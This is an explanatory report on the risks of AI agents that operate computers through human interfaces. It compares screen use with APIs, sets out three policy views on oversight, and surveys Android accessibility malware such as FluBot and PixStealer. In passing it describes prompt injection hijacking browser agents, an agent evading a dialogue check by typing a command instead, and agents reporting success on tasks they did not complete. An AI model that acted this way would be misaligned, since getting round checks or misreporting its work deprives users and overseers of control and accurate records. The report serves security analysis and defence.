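# Risks of AI agents that operate computers through interfaces designed for humans

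## How software operates a computer through the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. If its user wants to file an expense claim, the agent opens the website, fills in the form and presses the submit button, much as a person would. Several AI companies now sell models that work this way, but the technique is older. Screen readers for blind people have operated other programs' windows for decades. Offices run bots that copy figures from one window into another. Some malware taps through the apps on a phone after the owner grants it a permission meant for assistive software.

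The other way for one program to use another is through a structured API (application programming interface), which is made for programs and has named operations, typed inputs (each of a fixed kind, such as a date or a whole number) and defined replies. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods for adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar. With the API, an agent creates the meeting in a single call. Without it, the agent opens the calendar in a browser, finds the right day, fills in the fields and clicks to save, which takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes.

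People still have software operate programs through the screen, although it is slower, because it is often the only option. Any program a person can use has a screen, but many have no API or have one that lacks a needed function. Zhang and colleagues note that makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access on purpose, to keep control of their own ecosystem.

### A screen comes without a contract

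The publisher of a structured API makes something like a promise to the programmers who use it. A description in a standard format lists each operation, its inputs and its outputs, so callers don't have to guess. The OpenAPI Initiative maintains the best-known such format for web services. The API usually has versions, and a program written for one version keeps working as long as the provider supports that version.

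Servers can also give notice of change in a standard way. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a line that a server can add to its ordinary replies, giving the date from which the provider considers a function outdated. A companion line can give the date on which the function will probably stop responding. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023) defines a standard format for errors, because people can often make sense of an error page but programs have trouble doing so. The format gives each kind of error a fixed identifier, so a program that receives the identifier for "out of credit" can act on it without interpreting any prose.

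A web page or an app window offers none of this. Its designer can move the confirm button, rename it, or put a cookie notice in front of it, and has no duty to warn anyone, because people can look around and find the button again. When something goes wrong, the page shows an error message in red. To a program, that message is just more text on the page, and its wording may change.

Providers do sometimes break their APIs. Dalal and Wilde call their notice a hint, which providers may omit and callers should not rely on. But an API at least has a set place for warnings and errors, which a program can check.

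### Reading the screen

The simplest input is a screenshot, which captures whatever is on the display in any program. OpenAI's *computer using agent* works from raw pixels, with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and needs no special interface to the programs it operates. But the model has to find everything by looking, and small text can become illegible when the image is scaled down for it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a separate zoom action for file names, tab titles and button labels that the model cannot otherwise make out.

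A second source is the element tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and text that a program exposes to assistive software. Software reads it through an accessibility API, an operating-system interface that lets assistive software read what other programs display and act in them for the user. Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview* describes the Windows version. The desktop is the root, and the application windows are below it. Each window contains elements such as menus, toolbars, buttons and list boxes, and a list box contains its items. The tree may contain thousands of elements, so Windows builds parts of it only when a program needs them, and a program can request a filtered view that omits, for example, panels that exist only for layout.

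On a payment page, a tree like this would contain a text field named "Amount" and a button named "Confirm payment", which are far easier for a program to use than a picture of them. But each reading of the tree captures only one moment. Microsoft points out that the tree changes as elements appear, move or vanish. Google's *AccessibilityService*, the reference page for Android, adds that an element's data may already be out of date when a program reads it, since the window can change at any time. The accessibility API has documentation and version numbers like any other API, but the particular buttons of an app that a program reaches through it have neither.

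Web pages have a structure that the browser needs to draw them. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes an agent that receives this structure as a short text listing elements such as a link "Getting started", a text box "Search docs" and a button "Search", each with a reference number. To click the link, the agent gives its number instead of a position on the screen. The number still works if the layout shifts, but if the browser leaves the page or the page changes materially, the agent has to read the page again. Some content has no useful entry in the structure, including drawings that a page paints directly as pixels, embedded video, remote-desktop windows and many frames from other sites. For this content, the agent uses screenshots instead.

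### Acting, and why assistive software needs to

Software can operate a screen in two ways. It can have the operating system perform an element's action, such as pressing a button or scrolling a list. It can also simulate a tap, swipe, mouse click or keystroke at some position, and whatever is there receives the input. According to Google's *Create an accessibility service*, Android's accessibility services can do both, and can also press the Back button or open the notification panel.

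Disabled users need accessibility software to have broad powers. A screen reader such as Android's TalkBack speaks the contents of the display for someone who cannot see it. Switch Access lets a person who cannot use a touchscreen operate the phone with one or two physical switches, and voice control lets them operate it by speech. Microsoft's *Windows Automation API* gives the same two purposes for accessibility software on Windows, describing an interface to the user and operating it by means other than the standard ones. A blind person has to be able to use every app, including banking apps and apps whose developers did not consider blind users. If the screen reader could not press "Pay", its user would have to ask someone else to do it. The accessibility permission therefore lets software read and act across apps, with no list of approved tasks.

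Android's safeguards apply mostly when the user grants a service access. Google tells developers that only services for people with disabilities should use the accessibility interface, and a service starts only after the user has switched it on in the phone's settings. Google's *Developing an Accessibility Service for Android* shows the dialogue that then appears, in which the service requests permission to observe the user's actions, retrieve the contents of windows and perform gestures.

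### Fixed scripts and agent loops

A robotic process automation (RPA) bot is a scripted program that repeats an office task through the screens staff use. According to Mirispelakotuwa's *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, these bots appeal to companies because they work through existing user interfaces, so old systems can stay as they are, and because building one takes little technical skill. The paper cites a market estimate of about 18 billion dollars for 2024. The tasks are repetitive and follow rules. Someone works out the steps once (open the ledger, copy the invoice number, paste it into the payment form) and the bot repeats them. It finds each field by a stored rule called a selector. If a redesign of the screen breaks the selector, the bot may stop with an error or carry on and do the wrong thing.

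A computer-use agent uses a language model, rather than a script like the bot's, to choose each step after receiving the current state of the screen. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the security of these systems, divides the agent into perception, a "brain" that plans, and action. Its definition also includes agents that call APIs or type commands when they can, and many products combine these methods with using the screen.

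The model operates the computer in a loop. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, sends the model the task and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The harness, which OpenAI's *Computer use* describes as the hands on the keyboard and mouse, performs the click and sends a new screenshot, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model answers in words instead of with another action, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used a common test desktop called OSWorld, mostly set that limit at 15 or 20.

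In current products, the model checks the screen less often than this suggests. Anthropic lets Claude send several actions (such as click, type, press Enter) in one turn and look at the screen afterwards. OpenAI's current guide recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short programs that operate the interface, so one reply can contain a series of clicks with conditions and loops.

The loop also does not force the model to check its work. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. The model and harness communicate through a structured API with a dated version, typed inputs and a way to report errors. But a click at coordinates (512, 742) is a valid request whatever is at that spot, and a reply of "OK" confirms only that the harness clicked, not that the click had the intended effect.

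### One invoice, paid twice

In a hypothetical example, a small furniture maker owes its timber supplier 4,200 euros. The bookkeeper is already logged in to the firm's online bank in a browser and asks a computer-use agent to make the payment.

The agent opens the invoice and reads the supplier's name, account number, amount and due date. It switches to the bank's page, clicks "New payment", types the name, account number, amount and invoice number into their fields, picks a date from a calendar and clicks "Continue". The bank shows a summary. The agent compares it with the invoice, clicks "Confirm payment", and looks for a message that the payment has gone through. An RPA bot would follow the same steps, with every field and button specified in advance.

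That comes to about fifteen actions, most of which depend on the ones before. Zhang and colleagues observe that errors compound over such a chain. If each action had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, and nobody corrected any mistakes, all fifteen would be right about 86% of the time (0.99^15). A good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes, so the figure illustrates why checking matters and does not predict how often an agent would fail.

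Now suppose the bank has a structured API for payments. The agent, or a plain program, still has to get the details off the invoice. It then sends one request to create a payment of 4,200.00 euros to this account, with this invoice number, on this date. The bank's server either accepts the payment and returns an identifier, or refuses it and returns a coded reason. Nottingham and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer with a balance of 30 tries to buy something for 50. The reply contains the type of error, the balance and a reference to that particular refusal.

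The two routes can also differ in what else the agent could have done. In the browser, it works inside the bookkeeper's session, which would let it pay anybody, change the supplier's stored account number or download three years of statements, even though the job calls for only one payment to one supplier. Security engineers call this ambient authority, the power a program has because of the account or session it runs in, regardless of what its task needs. For the API, the bank could issue a credential with a scope, a stated limit on what the credential allows. The scope might permit payments only to known suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each, until the end of the month.

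Zhang and colleagues describe the same difference in general terms. A provider can protect each API operation separately, whereas an agent on a graphical interface may accidentally reach privileged or destructive functions. Their argument is based on design rather than measurements, and it assumes that the provider does protect each operation. An API key that gives access to the whole account also carries ambient authority. For tasks that require a logged-in session, Anthropic advises developers to give the agent a separate account with few privileges, which partly reduces the risk on a graphical interface.

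### What oversight consists of

Overseeing an agent means being able to know who acted, limit actions beforehand, see what was done, and stop or undo it. An overseer can have some of these abilities without the others, as the invoice example shows.

If the agent uses the bookkeeper's session, the bank's log may show the bookkeeper, making it hard to tell who acted. A credential issued only to the agent would appear in the log under the agent's own name. The agent's actions can also be limited in advance, either by a scope, as described above, or by the harness. For example, a sample program from OpenAI lets the model only take screenshots and left-click one particular control, and it checks the control's position again just before the click in case the page has moved. A developer has to write this kind of limit for the specific page.

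Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can watch an agent's clicks and typing as they happen, while API calls usually run out of sight and the user learns only the outcome. This visibility helps a bookkeeper who is watching the agent work. Someone checking a payment months later needs a stored record, and the payment's identifier and the API request that made it may be more useful for that than a long series of screenshots.

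To prevent an action, the user has to stop the agent before it acts. In an OpenAI demonstration, the agent fills in a reservation and waits for approval before submitting it, and the user can take over or stop the run at any point. Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to put the check before each individual action, because the model may otherwise complete a task of several steps in a single turn. In the invoice case, the user has to stop the agent before it clicks "Confirm payment". After that, recovering the 4,200 euros depends on the bank, the supplier and the payment method.

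## Three views on letting AI agents use the screen

The furniture maker's bank has to decide how to handle the bookkeeper's agent. It could keep the agent off its web pages and offer an API for payments instead. It could let the agent use the pages as the bookkeeper does. Or it could accept payments by either route and focus on checking each one before sending the money.

Companies and researchers have argued for three views. The API view is that autonomous agents should work through structured APIs instead of interfaces designed for people. The screen view is that an agent should use the screen as its user does, without needing permission from the software's owner. The effect view is that checking what each action does matters more than whether the agent uses an API or the screen. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and Google and OpenAI both have products that fit more than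 one.

### The API view: give agents an interface of their own

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, argue that researchers have focused on adapting agents to web pages when they should be helping to design interfaces for agents. They note that a screenshot leaves out whatever the page is not currently showing, such as the options in a closed menu. The page's full structure includes those options, but also a lot of detail that only the browser needs. For some pages it runs to more than a million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and its provider charges for. At 2 dollars per million tokens, an agent that read such a page at each of 20 steps would cost about 40 dollars per task. That is close to a worst case, and the short lists of elements that some browser agents now receive avoid much of the expense.

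Lù and colleagues also point out that a company can rewrite its website's code without changing how the site looks. An agent that reads the page's structure then faces a different page. Site owners who use CAPTCHA puzzles to keep out automated traffic have to make them harder as agents improve, which excludes some people too.

Lù and colleagues don't want agents to rely on websites' existing APIs, though. They consider those too narrow because an API may have no operation for something as ordinary as sorting a list of products. They also warn that an agent with a powerful key to a site's internal API could skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it on the page. They propose an "Agentic Web Interface", also made for programs, which could offer more actions than today's web APIs but fewer than a person has on the page. The user could pause the agent and change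 its task, and the site could queue agents so that they don't slow the service for people. Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so the safety and savings they describe are design goals.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, reach a similar position from software engineering. They want developers to divide software into small operations that an agent can run independently, each with published inputs, outputs, side effects and ways of failing. Where possible, an agent should be able to repeat an operation safely after an error, so that resending the request in the invoice example doesn't pay the supplier twice. People would still have screens but would use them more to supervise agents and handle exceptions. Wang and colleagues concede that APIs alone do not solve the problem, and that letting agents call operations by themselves raises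 its own security concerns.

Other researchers and companies have started to build such interfaces. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents VOIX, a framework that lets a website declare its actions to agents. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, is closer to everyday use. It lets a page register tools such as "checkout", each with stated inputs and outputs, for an agent in the browser to call. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP*, a Google guide first published in May 2026, says this should be more reliable than simulated clicking, because clicking takes many steps and "leaves each step open to interpretation by the agent". In Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration of booking an appointment, the agent has to interpret about 40 page elements without the standard and chooses among three tools with it. The demonstration page also describes the older method as vulnerable to prompt injection,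 meaning text or images placed where an agent will read them to make it obey someone other than its user.

WebMCP gained some large adopters in August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Shopify put WebMCP tools on every shop that uses its Liquid template system, and OpenAI added support to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app. OpenAI's *The WebMCP Challenge*, the page for a developers' contest, recommends that site owners define how agents can use their apps "instead of leaving agents to guess their way through your UI". OpenAI also sells models that find their way through user interfaces, and it has not given up that method. Its *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* presents the tools as a way for ChatGPT to avoid relying only on clicks and typing.

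Google has made a similar compromise on phones. *The Intelligent OS*, a February 2026 announcement from Android Developers, introduces AppFunctions, which lets an app offer named functions to assistants such as Gemini. It also describes a second system that operates the app's screen when no such function exists.

The demand to keep agents off the screen altogether comes mostly from companies whose services the agents were using. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) insisted that the assistant identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Kaba argued that this openness protects a provider's "right to monitor AI agents and restrict conduct" that harms customers. One example of harm in the letter is that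 Comet did not offer shoppers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. Security is a more serious example, because press reports had described attacks that hijacked Comet's assistant, and Amazon cannot manage the risk from an agent unless it can recognise it.

Kaba did not offer Perplexity an API. Amazon had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet. In a public statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which also order from other businesses for their customers. It argued that Comet has the same obligations.

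App owners in China have objected to the data that an agent's maker receives from the screen. The Doubao phone assistant, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, operates other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping. Zheng (2026), in *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration*, reports that Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff in January 2026 that recording users' screens and uploading the recordings to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". A screenshot of a chat also contains messages from people who never agreed to have them captured. An API can be designed to return only the item the agent needs.

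If the API view is right, the same model should make fewer mistakes when it calls declared operations than when it clicks, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes should produce errors that somebody notices. Narrow credentials should also prevent some harm that a logged-in session allows. The view would be seriously weakened if agents on the screen reported their own failures about as well as agents using APIs, or if companies routinely gave agents API keys for whole accounts and kept poor records of what the agents did.

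### The screen view: the agent stands in for its user

Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024 as a change from the earlier practice of building special environments to suit models. The company wrote that now "we can make the model fit the tools", and that Claude would take existing programs and "simply use them as a person would". In another announcement that month, Anthropic described its aim as teaching general computer skills. It admitted that Claude was slow, often made errors and could not yet drag or zoom. OpenAI followed in 2025 with Operator, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of an agent that makes software automation more general.

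The practical argument for this approach is that it lets agents use the many programs that lack a suitable API. The furniture maker's bank may never build a payments API for small customers, and the firm's invoices are due this month. Google makes the same argument to app makers, promising through Android Developers that screen automation will let agents use their apps with "zero code". Its early preview covers selected apps for food delivery, groceries and rides in the United States and Korea.

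Supporters also argue that a person can follow what an agent does on a screen. In Google's preview, users can watch the task in a live view and take over at any point, and Google designed Gemini to alert them before it makes a purchase. But the task runs in the background, so a user who is doing something else will see only notifications. This visibility also isn't unique to agents that click. Chrome for Developers makes the same claim for WebMCP, whose tools also run on the page in front of the user.

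The argument about permission is more fundamental, because better APIs would not resolve it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, starts from the old technical name for a browser, "user agent". People already block advertisements, translate pages and use screen readers without asking the website. The essay treats an AI assistant in the browser as another way for people to use a site on their own terms.

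According to the essay, Amazon would lose because sellers pay to place products near the top of its search results, and an agent can ignore those products and rank the rest by what its user wants. Amazon has little reason to provide an API for that, and the terms of its existing API for affiliates forbid apps that imitate its own shopping app. An agent that works on the page doesn't need Amazon to provide one, because "the Web interface becomes the API". The author adds that if a site's terms of use could dictate which software its visitors run, another site could use its terms to ban ad blockers.

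Educated Guesswork accepts that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, and that a site sees an agent with the user's cookies and passwords as basically the user. It replies that all browsers have security flaws, and that criminals have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers, such as ordinary card fraud. This is a reasonable answer to Amazon, but it is less reassuring for a bank, or for a user whose agent can also open their email.

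The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, made the competition argument with Mozilla and three other organisations in a brief to the court hearing the dispute. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. The groups argue that applying the law to Comet would give companies "veto power" over how people use public web pages, and that the same reasoning could apply to password managers and screen readers. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, so an assistant that compares shops is a rival. As a precedent, the groups cite an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year.

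The airfare figure concerns services that compare prices, which need much less access than an agent that buys things. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also relies on the fact that anyone can open most Amazon pages without logging in. Hardly anything useful at a bank is available without a login, so the brief's case for open access applies only partly to banks.

Both sides have money at stake. Perplexity sells the agent in question, and replied to Amazon that "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user" (Engadget). Platforms earn money from the user attention that agents would save. In *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal*, Xiong reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, explained the Doubao dispute by saying that shopping apps depend on browsing and advertising, and an assistant that goes straight to the purchase skips both. A commercial motive doesn't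 make a security complaint false, and Amazon's complaint about hijacked agents would be serious whoever made it.

So far, the courts have given the screen view limited support. A federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from letting Comet's assistant into Amazon's store, but an appeals court lifted that order on 4 August 2026. According to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court reasoned that the user "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help, because the browser on the user's own computer contacts Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never do so directly. The judges confined the ruling to this meaning of "access" and to Comet's dealings with Amazon. Wilson Sonsini warns that other claims, such as those based on contract, remain possible.

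The line between Perplexity and its user is also less firm than the ruling may suggest. Educated Guesswork points out that the company could move the model onto the user's machine, or change the agent's behaviour remotely, and the technical answer to "who is acting?" would hardly change. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, raises the underlying question about the Doubao phone, which is whether an agent also needs the app's agreement if users own their data and have told it to act for them. Supporters of the screen view consider the user's instruction sufficient.

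Parts of this view can be tested. If it is right, better models should close most of the gap in reliability between clicking and calling an API, and users watching the screen should catch a useful share of mistakes before they happen. Companies that publish tools for agents should tend to leave out functions that would help a competitor. The view would be hard to defend if capable agents kept reporting success on tasks they had not completed, if hostile pages kept redirecting them, or if hardly any users watched. If most companies offered complete and open APIs, the argument about competition would no longer apply, and the screen would be only a stopgap for old software.

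### The effect view: check what the action does

Some security researchers think safeguards should not depend on whether an agent uses the screen or an API. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to grant someone read access to one code repository. The dialogue box on the screen has a proper check, but a typed command can change the same stored permissions without triggering it. An agent can therefore avoid the check by using the command instead of the dialogue box.

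They also worry about combinations of permitted actions. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file through one interface and to send messages outside the company through another. Each action is acceptable by itself, but together they leak the file. A check that covers only one interface or one action at a time will miss the leak.

Zhu and Wang therefore want software to translate every action into a common description of its effect, including who is acting, what they are changing, who receives it and how much is involved. They would then apply one policy to that description, whether the agent clicked, typed a command or called an API. In the invoice example, a click on "Confirm payment" and an API request would both be described as a payment of 4,200 euros from the firm to its timber supplier. Their proposal follows complete mediation, an old principle of computer security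 that requires a check on every access to a protected resource.

Zhu and Wang discuss two systems that take similar approaches: CSAgent, which applies one set of policies to screens, APIs and command lines, and AIRGuard, which checks an agent's authority at the moment it acts. They also cite tests with HarnessSecurity-Bench, which showed that blocking a command could leave other paths open through tools the agent was still allowed to use. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view, but it keeps the agent on the screen and limits what untrusted content there can make it do.

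The effect view fits some facts that are awkward for the other two. An API can have fewer safeguards than the page it replaces, as Lù and colleagues' warning about powerful API keys shows. API use and screen use also overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe vendors who put an API in front of an old program, so that a single call for a financial report sets off the usual clicks in that program. Such a product is hard to classify as one or the other.

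Checking an action requires knowing what it will do before it happens. An API request names its operation, but for a click the checking software has to work out from the page what the button is for. This is the same problem of interpretation that supporters of the API view object to. Zhu and Wang's guarantees cover only the routes that the operator has listed, so a forgotten route gets no protection. The bank can check a payment more easily than software on the bookkeeper's computer can, because it receives the amount and the recipient in a defined form however the payment arrives. But the bank doesn't know which invoice the bookkeeper meant to pay.

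If the effect view is right, serious incidents should correlate more strongly with missing checks than with the type of interface. An API key with no limits should be about as dangerous as an open browser session, and an agent that uses the screen should be fairly safe if its actions are strictly checked. The strongest evidence against this view would be a finding that developers cannot reliably determine the effect of a click in ordinary software. Checks would then work well mainly where an API already names the operation, so the type of interface would matter a great deal.

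### Five questions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much say a shop should have over its customers' software. Much of the rest depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Can anyone narrow the permission to act as the user? If phone makers' rules, or a browser's, could confine an agent to one app or one task, the API view would lose much of its argument about ambient authority.

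2. Do AI agents fail silently? A silent failure is a run that does the wrong thing or nothing, yet appears in the records as a success. The screen view needs agents that notice when a page has changed and admit when they are stuck. Supporters of the API view expect clicking to hide more failures than calling an API does.

3. Can an agent withstand a hostile screen? This matters most for the screen view, because an agent that acts as its user lends the user's powers to anyone who can mislead it. Supporters of the effect view can tolerate an agent that is sometimes fooled, provided that the check stops the harmful action.

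4. Can a service tell an agent from its user? A company cannot enforce a ban on agents, or special terms for them, if it can't recognise them. On the screen view the service may have no right to know.

5. Do structured APIs give better limits and records in practice? The API view depends on a yes. Supporters of the effect view would expect the answer to vary with the credential that the company issues and the checks behind it.

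## How malware has used accessibility permissions

Criminals used malware to operate other people's phones through the screen years before AI companies sold agents that do the same. The malware relied on the Android accessibility permission that screen readers need. The resulting thefts show how much software can do once it acts as the user, but they reveal less about AI agents, which aren't designed to steal.

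### What one permission gave

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a game cannot read a banking app or press its buttons. *DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of almost 10,000 malware samples, describes the accessibility service as an exception. When a window opens, a button is pressed or text changes, Android sends a notice to each accessibility service that has registered for such events. The notice identifies the element that changed and its place in the element tree. The service can then read the rest of the tree, press a button or fill in a field.

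With this access, malware could read a bank balance, a private message or a login code in an authenticator app. Xu and colleagues found that 471 of 545 samples from the Bianlian malware family could copy codes from Google Authenticator. These codes are supposed to protect an account even if a thief learns the password, but the same app could collect both.

Malware could also track what the owner typed. SRLabs' *When your phone gets sick* (2021) describes how FluBot, a trojan that stole banking passwords, sent the contents of a text field to the criminals' server each time the victim added or deleted a character. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) explains that Android removes the contents of fields it identifies as containing passwords before an accessibility service receives them. Yet *AccessiLeaks* (2019) found that switching on an accessibility service left 72%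 of the top finance apps open to eavesdropping, which exposed logins and passwords.

Malware with accessibility permission can also approve Android's own requests for consent. DoubleLocker, a ransomware family in Xu and colleagues' sample, needed its victim to approve only accessibility access. It then approved the system's other requests itself, becoming a device administrator and the phone's home screen. After that, pressing the Home button brought up a demand for about $50 in bitcoin. FluBot used the permission to protect itself by closing the settings page from which the owner could have removed it.

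### Warnings from researchers

Academics had described much of this before it became common. *On Malware Leveraging the Android Accessibility Framework* (Kraunelis, Chen and colleagues, 2014), presented at a conference in December 2013, introduced a new type of malware built on that framework. In *A11y Attacks* (2014), Jang, Song and colleagues tested Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android and found twelve attacks, one of which was already public.

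Jang and colleagues traced many of the attacks to the assumption that a click on "Yes" proves a person agreed. Operating systems require this confirmation before dangerous actions, but accessibility software can also produce the click. None of the four systems gave apps a precise way to tell whether a click came from the mouse or from another program.

They also explained why no single part of the system could fix this. The operating system can restrict which programs send clicks, but it has no information about what a click does inside a particular app. The app has that information, but it could not reliably identify who or what had pressed its button. Assistive software is closest to the user, but it may itself be the malware.

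Android had the most complete checks of the four, since a user had to switch on each accessibility service by hand. The researchers found no restrictions after that. Their test malware had no permission to use the internet, but it could send out stolen data by operating the Gmail app, which had that permission. Zhu and Wang later warned of the same kind of problem in AI agents, where permitted actions can be harmful in combination.

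Fratantonio and colleagues combined the accessibility permission with a second one, which lets an app draw over other apps. With accessibility alone, malware risks discovery because the victim may see the phone operating itself. If it can also draw over the screen, it controls both the phone's input and what the owner sees. The researchers asked 20 people to use a test app and then log in to Facebook with a test account. Meanwhile, the app tricked them into enabling accessibility, installed a second app with every permission and stole the password. None of them noticed the attack or could point to anything unusual, even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious. The sample was small and the participants had no money of their own at stake, but the result suggests that an ordinary user is unlikely to spot a well-hidden attack.

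Google acknowledged these findings but did not fully fix the problems, many of which came from Android's design. Kalysch, Bove and Müller sent Google seven bug reports over the next winter (*How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, 2018). Google declined to fix three and gave the other four either a low severity rating or no rating that merited a security bulletin.

A strict limit on the permission would have forced Google to break some popular products or find a way to exempt them, while also preserving access for screen readers. Fratantonio and colleagues found that 24 of the 4,455 top apps on Google Play used the accessibility service, none of which was purely for disabled people. Most were security tools such as password managers and antivirus apps. Google has since narrowed the permission in several ways.

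### From stolen passwords to direct transfers

SRLabs analysed a sample of FluBot that was circulating in Germany in July 2021. The malware had been active since December 2020 and spread through text messages with links to a fake app. FluBot sent its server a list of the apps on the phone, and the server returned imitation login pages for the banks and cryptocurrency services it recognised. FluBot also made itself the phone's default messaging app so it could text the link to more people.

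FluBot's operators still had to use the passwords it stole. *PixStealer* (Wernik and Melnykov, September 2021) describes malware of the same name that made the payment itself. The malware appeared on Google Play as a cashback service for PagBank, a Brazilian bank. When the victim opened the app, it asked for the accessibility permission, supposedly to activate the cashback, and then told the victim to open the PagBank app.

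After the victim logged in, PixStealer pressed the button that reveals the balance, read the figure and covered the screen with a message asking the victim to wait. Behind the message, it opened the transfer page, entered the whole balance as the amount and the thief's taxpayer number as the recipient, and sent the money through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

PixStealer's only function was to find a few buttons and fields in a particular app and use them in the right order. It stole no passwords and never contacted a server. The bookkeeper's agent in the invoice example uses an app in nearly the same way when it pays the timber supplier. PixStealer's transfer was theft because the attacker chose the recipient and amount, and the malware displayed a message that hid the transfer from the account's owner.

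Wernik and Melnykov published a video of the whole sequence working, but gave no figures for victims or losses. They also found a related program, MalRhino, which could fetch new instructions for six Brazilian banking apps. PixStealer was simpler and harder to detect, but its developers could not adapt it once it was on a phone.

### Why the bank saw nothing unusual

PagBank had strong protection against stolen passwords. Before it allowed Pix transfers from a phone, the customer had to log in with a password and a texted code, then upload identity documents and take a selfie, which bank staff checked by hand. A thief who knew the password, or had even taken over the phone number, could not simply make a transfer from another phone, but PixStealer ran on the customer's own phone, which had already passed these checks.

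On-device fraud is theft carried out from the victim's own phone and logged-in session. Banks look for signs that a stranger is using an account, such as an unfamiliar phone or a login from an unusual place. As Malwarebytes' *ToxicPanda 2.0 can take over your Android phone and banking apps* (2026) explains, a criminal who controls the victim's phone also takes over its internet address, its banking session and the behaviour the bank associates with it. Checking that the phone belongs to the customer therefore doesn't catch the fraud, and texted codes don't help much because they arrive on the same phone.

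Such thefts are still happening. *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026) reports that police in Taiwan received more than 100 complaints about money vanishing from online accounts between September and 21 November 2026, with losses of over 17.42 million Taiwan dollars. Investigators found an accessibility trojan on some of the victims' phones. In other cases, someone had logged in from an unknown device, which a device check can catch, so the total includes more than on-device fraud.

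The bank still sees the payment, and a transfer that empties an account to a new recipient is suspicious whichever phone it comes from. *Albiriox Exposed* (2025), an analysis by the fraud-prevention company Cleafy, recommends that banks combine signals from the phone with the customer's behaviour and anything odd about the transaction. Fraud is harder to detect when the thief takes a modest sum, because the payment may look like any other.

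### Longer target lists, and a market for the tools

Criminals can now rent this kind of malware instead of writing it. Cleafy first saw Albiriox in September 2025, and by October its developers were renting it out for $650 a month, later $720. A renter can watch the victim's phone live and remotely tap, swipe and type on it, while a black screen hides the activity from the owner. Unlike with PixStealer, a person chooses each step, so Albiriox doesn't need a script for every bank.

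Albiriox contained a list of more than 400 banking, payment and cryptocurrency apps from around the world. The one early campaign that Cleafy describes targeted only people in Austria, and the fake login pages did not yet imitate individual apps. The list is better evidence of what the developers hoped to attack than of how many banks' customers had lost money.

ToxicPanda has grown in a similar way. Cleafy's *ToxicPanda* describes a rise in infections with the original version in late October 2024, when its operators had begun to target Europe and Latin America. That version targeted 16 banking apps. In August 2026, the mobile security company Zimperium (2026) announced that ToxicPanda 2.0 targeted 349 financial apps in 16 countries and accepted 167 remote commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps*, its method for stealing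 PINs covers 140 apps, so it cannot steal PINs from every app it targets.

Paganini (2026), in *ToxicPanda 2.0 Gets a Major Upgrade, Expanding Attacks Across 16 Countries*, reports that the new version of ToxicPanda also uses accessibility to switch on a feature meant for app developers, which it then uses to give itself more permissions without the usual requests to the owner. But Malwarebytes stresses that ToxicPanda's operators still have to persuade someone to install the app and grant the first permission.

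Other counts suggest that banking malware as a whole has grown. ThaiCERT's *Four New Android Malware Families Target Over 800 Banking Apps Worldwide* (2026) reported the four families in April. FF News' *New Zimperium Report Finds Banking Malware Expands Global Reach* (2026) says that Zimperium tracked 34 active families in 2025, aimed at 1,243 financial institutions in 90 countries. Profit's *Android Trojan banking malware attacks rise 56% in 2025* (2026) gives figures from Kaspersky, another security company, which include banking trojans that do not use accessibility. Both companies sell protection against such malware and count what their own systems detect. Their figures are strong evidence that the threat is widespread, but they don't measure how much money criminals took through the accessibility permission.

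### Windows malware came later and did less

On the version of Windows that Jang and colleagues tested, any program, including malware, could use the accessibility interface without asking the user. Windows stopped ordinary programs from controlling those with higher privileges, but most programs ran at the same level and could control each other.

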